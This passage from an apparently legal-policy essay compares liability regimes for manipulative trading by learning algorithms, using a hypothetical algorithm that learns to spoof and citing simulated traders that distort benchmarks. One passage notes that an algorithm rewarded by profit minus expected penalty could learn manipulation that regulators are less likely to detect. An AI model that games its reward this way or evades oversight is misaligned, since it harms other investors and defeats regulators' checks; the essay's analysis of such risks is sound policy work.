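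Controls also have to work in practice. Lofchie, in *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*, describes a firm that set its limits too high to be effective. Its erroneous orders disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014 and caused "mini-flash crashes". Fletcher's 2021 article links such crashes to manipulation, but here the SEC could punish the firm simply for its failed controls.

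Knight is a good precedent for liability without intent but an imperfect one for manipulation. Its program lost so much money that the firm already had every reason to prevent a repeat, and the fine was less than 3% of the loss. A learning algorithm that marks the close makes money, so its owner has no financial reason to stop it, and it may never send an order large enough to breach a limit.

The duty to have controls for regulatory compliance is more promising. A broker cannot see intent in an order, so a reasonable system has to look for suspicious patterns, such as large orders that a trader nearly always cancels before anyone can fill them. If a broker had no such surveillance, the SEC could bring a case over the missing controls without proving manipulation. The SEC would have a harder case if the broker had looked but missed a new pattern.

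### Employees, firms and vendors

Knight also shows the danger of holding one person responsible. The technician who missed the server made the last mistake, but he had no control over the decision to leave old code in place, the reuse of the switch or the lack of automatic limits. Punishing him would have done little to make the next installation safer. The SEC issued its order against the firm alone.

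FINRA's rule leaves out junior developers, which partly avoids holding people responsible for decisions they don't control. But a lead developer may still lack the power to delay a launch, pay for more testing or switch off a profitable program. Anyone given ultimate responsibility needs that power too, or firms could fill the role with someone expendable. The chief executive's certificate under the market access rule helps because it puts a duty on the person who controls the budget.

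Fining individuals also does little to deter firms. Suppose a program earns its firm $10 million through manipulation, and the named developer faces a one-in-ten chance of a $500,000 fine. His expected fine is $50,000. The firm could raise his salary by that amount, or by more if he dislikes risk, and still keep nearly all of the profit. A ban from the industry is harder for the firm to offset, and so is a penalty on the firm that exceeds its gain.

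The firm should therefore bear most of the liability. It collects the profit, decides how much to spend on testing and can watch the program trade. Named individuals would answer for what they controlled: testing the program in a market that reacted to its orders, setting sensible limits and acting on warnings. This would be a form of negligence, meaning liability for failing to take reasonable care, which is a milder standard than Fletcher and Le's wording suggests.

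Under the SEC's 2016 order, a broker is responsible for its algorithm's activities no matter who built it. If the broker buys an off-the-shelf program from a vendor, the employee who monitors the program must register, but the vendor's developers need not. This is a sensible starting point because a regulator can go straight to the broker without first working out who wrote the code. But a vendor may refuse to show its customers how the program works, leaving brokers liable for a program they can't inspect. Brokers could bargain for test results and a promise of compensation, but small brokers have little bargaining power. There is therefore a case for making vendors directly liable when they hide a known defect or make misleading claims about their testing.

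### The rules in late 2026

Regulators have not adopted Fletcher and Le's main proposal. Brokers work under the SEC's market access rule and FINRA's registration and supervision requirements, which date from before learning algorithms became a pressing concern.

The SEC has shown limited interest in new rules on AI trading. Its draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 gives AI "surprisingly little attention", according to The Hill's *The SEC Can and Should Use AI to Create a Fairer Market* (2026). Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* highlights executive pay, cryptocurrency and possible changes to brokers' record-keeping. The record-keeping changes could matter a good deal, because records are often the best evidence of why a program behaved as it did. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the agency about AI agents that trade for retail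 customers, and their concerns include the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

The CFTC has been more active, but it favours lighter regulation. Its chairman, Michael Selig, wants "principles-based regulation" and fewer compliance burdens, according to Orrick's *CFTC chair outlines actions to ‘future-proof’ derivatives market* (2026). Fletcher and Le thought principles-based regulation too vague when regulators use it alone.

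On October 28, 2026, the CFTC held the first of a series of public forums on new technology. One panel was to discuss whether and how the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for someone, and the agenda proposed no new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). CFTC chair Selig asked who is accountable for what such software does, EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports. He promised a "grounded" approach and invited industry comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* suggests that some rules may be coming.

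According to John Lothian News, some in the industry have suggested replacing manual audits with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. This could have caught a fault like Knight's, where the program failed to stop once it had filled an order. Manipulation is harder to catch this way, because someone would first have to define it precisely without mentioning intent.

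## How other liability regimes would treat the same conduct

In a hypothetical case, a brokerage firm's learning algorithm has 10,000 shares to sell at $20.00. It places large buy orders, other traders mistake them for real demand, and the price rises to $20.05. The algorithm sells its shares for an extra $500, then cancels the buy orders. Nobody told it to do this. Its goal was to get the best price, and it found the method by trial and error, much as the simulated traders learned to distort a benchmark.

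A person who did this deliberately would be spoofing. Under current US securities law, a regulator would need to find somebody at the firm who had a manipulative purpose or recklessly ignored the danger, and it probably couldn't do so after one episode. Under Fletcher's harm-based test, liability would depend on the five cents instead. Other scholars and legislators have proposed different ways to hold the firm liable.

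### Failure to supervise

Scopino would use an existing rule, CFTC Regulation 166.3, adopted in 1978, which requires firms registered with the agency to supervise their employees and agents diligently. A firm breaks the rule if its supervisory system is inadequate or if it doesn't operate the system with care. The agency need not prove any other violation, so it would not have to show that anyone meant to spoof. It would ask what a reasonably prudent registered firm would have done.

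The rule covers futures and other derivatives, so it would apply to the invented case only if the algorithm traded those instead of shares. But self-regulatory bodies in the securities markets have enforced similar duties. In 2013 they fined the broker Newedge for failing to stop its clients' computer-driven trading, some of it apparently spoofing, which had gone on for nearly four years.

Scopino's best precedents are two settlements with currency dealers, FXCM in 2011 and FXDD in 2013. Prices on their electronic platforms often moved between a customer's click and the trade. The platforms passed on moves that hurt the customer but not moves that helped. The CFTC did not allege fraud, and Scopino suggests this may be because scienter would have been hard to establish. Instead, it charged both firms with failing to supervise the people who set up and monitored the platforms. FXCM paid about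 $8.3 million in restitution, plus penalties.

A single $500 episode would make a weak case, since the CFTC has accepted that one wrongful act does not prove bad supervision. But if the algorithm repeated this twenty times a day for 250 trading days, it would make $2.5 million. A firm with no alert for large orders that it almost always cancelled would then struggle to call its supervision diligent. Its best defence would be that it noticed the pattern, investigated and reasonably concluded that the trading had not distorted the market.

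This is probably the easiest claim to bring without new legislation. But in most of the decided cases somebody had also broken another rule, and the cases on electronic platforms settled, so the firms never tested the theory in court. The rule also does not directly cover unregistered traders, and the buyers who overpaid could not sue under it. Scopino therefore suggests that the CFTC could write a rule making registered firms liable for negligence when their automated systems engage in specified improper practices.

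### Treating the algorithm's acts as the firm's

Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, starts from employment law, which generally makes a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. He would extend this liability to algorithms that a company both controls and benefits from. Signs of control include the power to design, monitor, modify, override or shut down the program.

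The firm in the invented case had all of these powers and kept the $500, so its algorithm's orders would count as its own acts. This removes a perverse incentive, because a company that is liable for its traders' manipulation but not for manipulation by its software has a reason to automate even where automation would otherwise be unprofitable.

Diamantis's rule attributes only the act of spoofing to the firm, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the firm had a guilty state of mind. In other work, he has proposed inferring that state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which would help against a firm whose algorithm spoofed every day but not much if the algorithm did it only once.

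For trading, this leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved. The orders go to the exchange in the firm's name, and the SEC already treats a broker as responsible for what its algorithms do, no matter who built them. The rule would matter more if a vendor leased the algorithm to the firm, kept the power to change it and took a share of the profits. A court would then have to decide which company had enough control over the algorithm and benefited enough from it. Diamantis admits that this would be costly and unpredictable, but thinks companies would quickly find ways around a more precise rule.

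### Objective standards for programs without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs lack intentions, the law should hold the programs, and the people and organisations behind them, to objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could disregard intention and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability. In their view, a firm should not get an easier standard because it replaced a person with a program.

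Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the approach also applies to trading algorithms. If an algorithm repeatedly places large buy orders just before it sells and cancels them just after, a court could presume that the cancellations were intended. Evidence like that in *Coscia*, where large and small orders had very different fill rates, would support the presumption. Without such a pattern, the presumption would be dangerous, because market makers can also foresee that they will cancel most of their orders.

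What a firm can foresee also changes over time. Ten years ago, a firm might not have expected a program rewarded only for profit to learn to spoof. Researchers have since published several demonstrations of this, so surprise is now a much weaker excuse.

### The FAIRR Act and newer proposals

Senator Warner's bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, would have replaced scienter with a defence of reasonable steps. In the invented case, the parties would argue about what the firm did beforehand, such as whether it tested the program in a market that reacted to its orders or limited how often the program could cancel, rather than about what the firm wanted. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

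"Reasonable steps" is vague. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, favour rules that vary with the risks of the particular AI method and cover the program's whole life. Under such rules, a program that keeps learning from live trading would need more checks than one with preset rules, and a court could judge the firm's precautions against the checks required.

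More recent measures deal with AI generally. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The firm could not use that defense if the buyers sued under state law, but a federal manipulation claim would still require proof of scienter. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. The bill would matter most if the firm had bought the algorithm from a vendor.

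### Azzutti's proposals for the European Union

In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) proposes combining a harm-based definition of manipulation with new liability rules. One definition he considers, from the legal scholar Matthijs Nelemans, covers trading that puts pressure on a price without information to justify it. The invented case easily fits this definition because nobody at the firm had any reason to think the shares were worth $20.05. In harder cases, regulators would have to decide how much information is enough, which Azzutti concedes is difficult.

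A numerical definition might also let firms build the law into their programs. Azzutti discusses a "deterrence formula", which could work by changing what the algorithm tries to maximise:

reward = profit − *p* × *F*

Here *p* and *F* are again the chance of punishment and the penalty. A learning algorithm could raise this reward by avoiding manipulation, or by lowering *p* by finding manipulation that regulators are less likely to notice. A fixed limit on suspicious order patterns would be safer.

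For serious violations, Azzutti would hold the firm criminally liable for recklessness unless it could prove otherwise, with documents showing its precautions and a legitimate business reason for the trades. He would treat a firm's inability to explain its algorithm's behaviour as sufficient proof of recklessness. That is very harsh on firms that use learning algorithms, because they often cannot explain individual orders. His proposal comes close to strict criminal liability and is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

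His administrative regime is easier to defend. Firms would be strictly liable for manipulation, with a possible cap on fines and compensation, and could insure themselves or pay into a compensation fund. Exchanges that neglected their duty to oversee algorithms would be liable too. He suggests, as one sanction, making the firm hand over its profit. This would deter very little by itself, because with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the firm would expect to pay back $50 of its $500 profit.

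Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, courts would have presumed that a company was careless if it broke certain requirements of the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Yadav's case for making exchanges pay

Yadav, writing in 2016 mostly about preset programs and accidents, argues that intent, negligence and strict liability all work badly in automated markets. An intent standard covers familiar schemes such as spoofing, but not firms that disrupt the market while pursuing a lawful strategy. Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing, even if its small error spread across several exchanges. Raising the standard of care might produce more violators than regulators could pursue and push firms into riskier trading to recover their compliance costs.

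Yadav thinks strict liability depends on firms being able to predict the harm they will cause. A toymaker that expects 5% of its toys to be defective can set money aside for claims, but a trading firm cannot do the same for a crash that depends on how thousands of other programs react. If even a modest mistake could bankrupt the firm, it may as well choose the riskiest and most profitable strategy.

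Suppose the algorithm's buy orders lead other programs to bid the price up to $22, then the orders vanish and the price collapses on every exchange. Yadav would make the exchange where the trouble began pay whatever the firm could not. The exchange would be strictly liable because it sees the orders first and can halt trading, but its dependence on traders' fees would otherwise give it a reason to be lenient. Exchanges would also pool money in a "market disruption fund". Injured investors could claim from the fund, which would then pursue the firm.

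Fletcher accepts that exchanges would pass on the cost in higher fees. She also suggests slowing trading by fractions of a second to give exchanges a better chance of containing an error. In the ordinary version of the case, the exchange would pay nothing because the firm can afford the $500.

### Should a careful firm have to pay?

The supervision rule and the FAIRR Act would excuse a careful firm, but Azzutti's administrative regime would not. To illustrate the difference, suppose a program earns its firm $25,000 a year and does $50,000 of harm to other traders. Testing it properly costs $20,000 and reduces the harm to $10,000.

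Under negligence, the firm tests the program, owes nothing for the remaining $10,000 of harm and makes $5,000. Under strict liability, it also pays for that harm, so it loses $5,000 and retires the program. That is the better result here because the harm exceeds the firm's profit. But if the program also benefited other investors by making the shares easier to trade, strict liability could remove a useful program. This concern is close to Diamantis's objection that strict liability would discourage innovation.

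The experiments support dropping the intent requirement. Whether careful firms should be liable depends on how much harm remains after good testing, which the simulations were not designed to measure.

### The firm or its employees

Most of these regimes place liability primarily on the firm, whereas Fletcher and Le propose giving a named developer ultimate responsibility. Azzutti considers Orlando Cosme's argument for prosecuting individuals rather than firms, which is that personal liability deters more strongly than a charge against the company and that the high standard of proof in criminal trials confines punishment to the worst cases. Azzutti replies that it may be impossible to trace a learning algorithm's behaviour to one person. He would hold the firm liable and let it work out afterwards which employees were at fault.

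The evidence supports his position in cases like the hypothetical one. Prosecutors failed to convict Thakkar even though his customer had confessed to spoofing, whereas the SEC penalised Knight without identifying a guilty employee. Individual liability is still useful when somebody knew what the program was doing, such as a manager who saw the cancellations and left it running.

### Measuring the harm

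The $500 is an accurate measure of harm only if the price would otherwise have stayed at $20.00. If good news would have raised it by three cents anyway, the algorithm added only two cents, or $200. Economists could use similar shares to estimate what the price would have been without the algorithm.

The causes of crashes are much harder to establish. In 2010 the SEC and the CFTC blamed that year's Flash Crash on one seller's program. In 2015 the CFTC and the Justice Department pointed to Sarao, whose false orders allegedly made up about 29% of all sell orders in the relevant futures market. Yadav uses the two accounts to show that investigators can reach different conclusions about the same event. After prices in the US Treasury market swung sharply in October 2014, officials found several contributing factors but no single cause.

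This counts against any regime that bases liability on the size of the harm, including Fletcher's and, for large disruptions, Yadav's own. A supervision claim avoids most of the difficulty because the poor supervision is itself the violation.

### Losses larger than the firm

Suppose a firm has $10 million and its algorithm has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of losses. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose at most its $10 million, so its own expected cost is only $10,000 a year and it has far too little reason to invest in safety. Raising the fine would not help, because the firm could not pay more than it has.

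Knight's errors nearly bankrupted it, so the danger is real. Goldman Sachs was luckier when a faulty algorithm bought about 800,000 options contracts in seventeen minutes, because the exchanges agreed to unwind the trades. Both cases were accidents, however, and most trading firms could repay Coscia's spoofing profits several times over. Yadav's objection is therefore strong for crashes but weak for small, profitable manipulation.

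Insurance would help with large losses if insurers could estimate the risk, but they have few cases to learn from. Insurance would also weaken deterrence unless firms with better testing paid lower premiums.

### The regimes side by side

The table shows how each regime would treat the original $500 case, with two exceptions. Scopino's claim is for a case in which the algorithm traded futures, and Yadav's is for the version in which prices collapse.

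| Regime | Who is liable | What the claimant must prove | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current securities law | Anyone with scienter, and usually the firm through them | Manipulative purpose or, for some claims, recklessness | Nobody had the required state of mind |
| Fletcher's harm-based test | Probably the firm | Harm to the market | Not specified |
| Scopino | The firm, if registered with the CFTC | Inadequate or careless supervision | Diligent monitoring and investigation |
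| Diamantis | The firm that controls and benefits from the algorithm | Control, benefit and a guilty corporate state of mind | Any of the three is missing |
| Ayres and Balkin | The people and firms behind the algorithm | Conduct that breaches an objective standard | Reasonable care, unless liability is strict |
| FAIRR Act (lapsed) | The deployer | A violation, without scienter | Reasonable steps to prevent it |
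| Azzutti, criminal | The firm | Apparent manipulation; the firm must then disprove recklessness | Documented precautions and a legitimate reason |
| Azzutti, administrative | The firm, and the exchange if it neglected oversight | Manipulation under a harm-based definition | For the firm, none based on care |
| Yadav | The firm, then the exchange for any shortfall | Losses traceable to that exchange that the firm cannot pay | For the exchange, none based on care |
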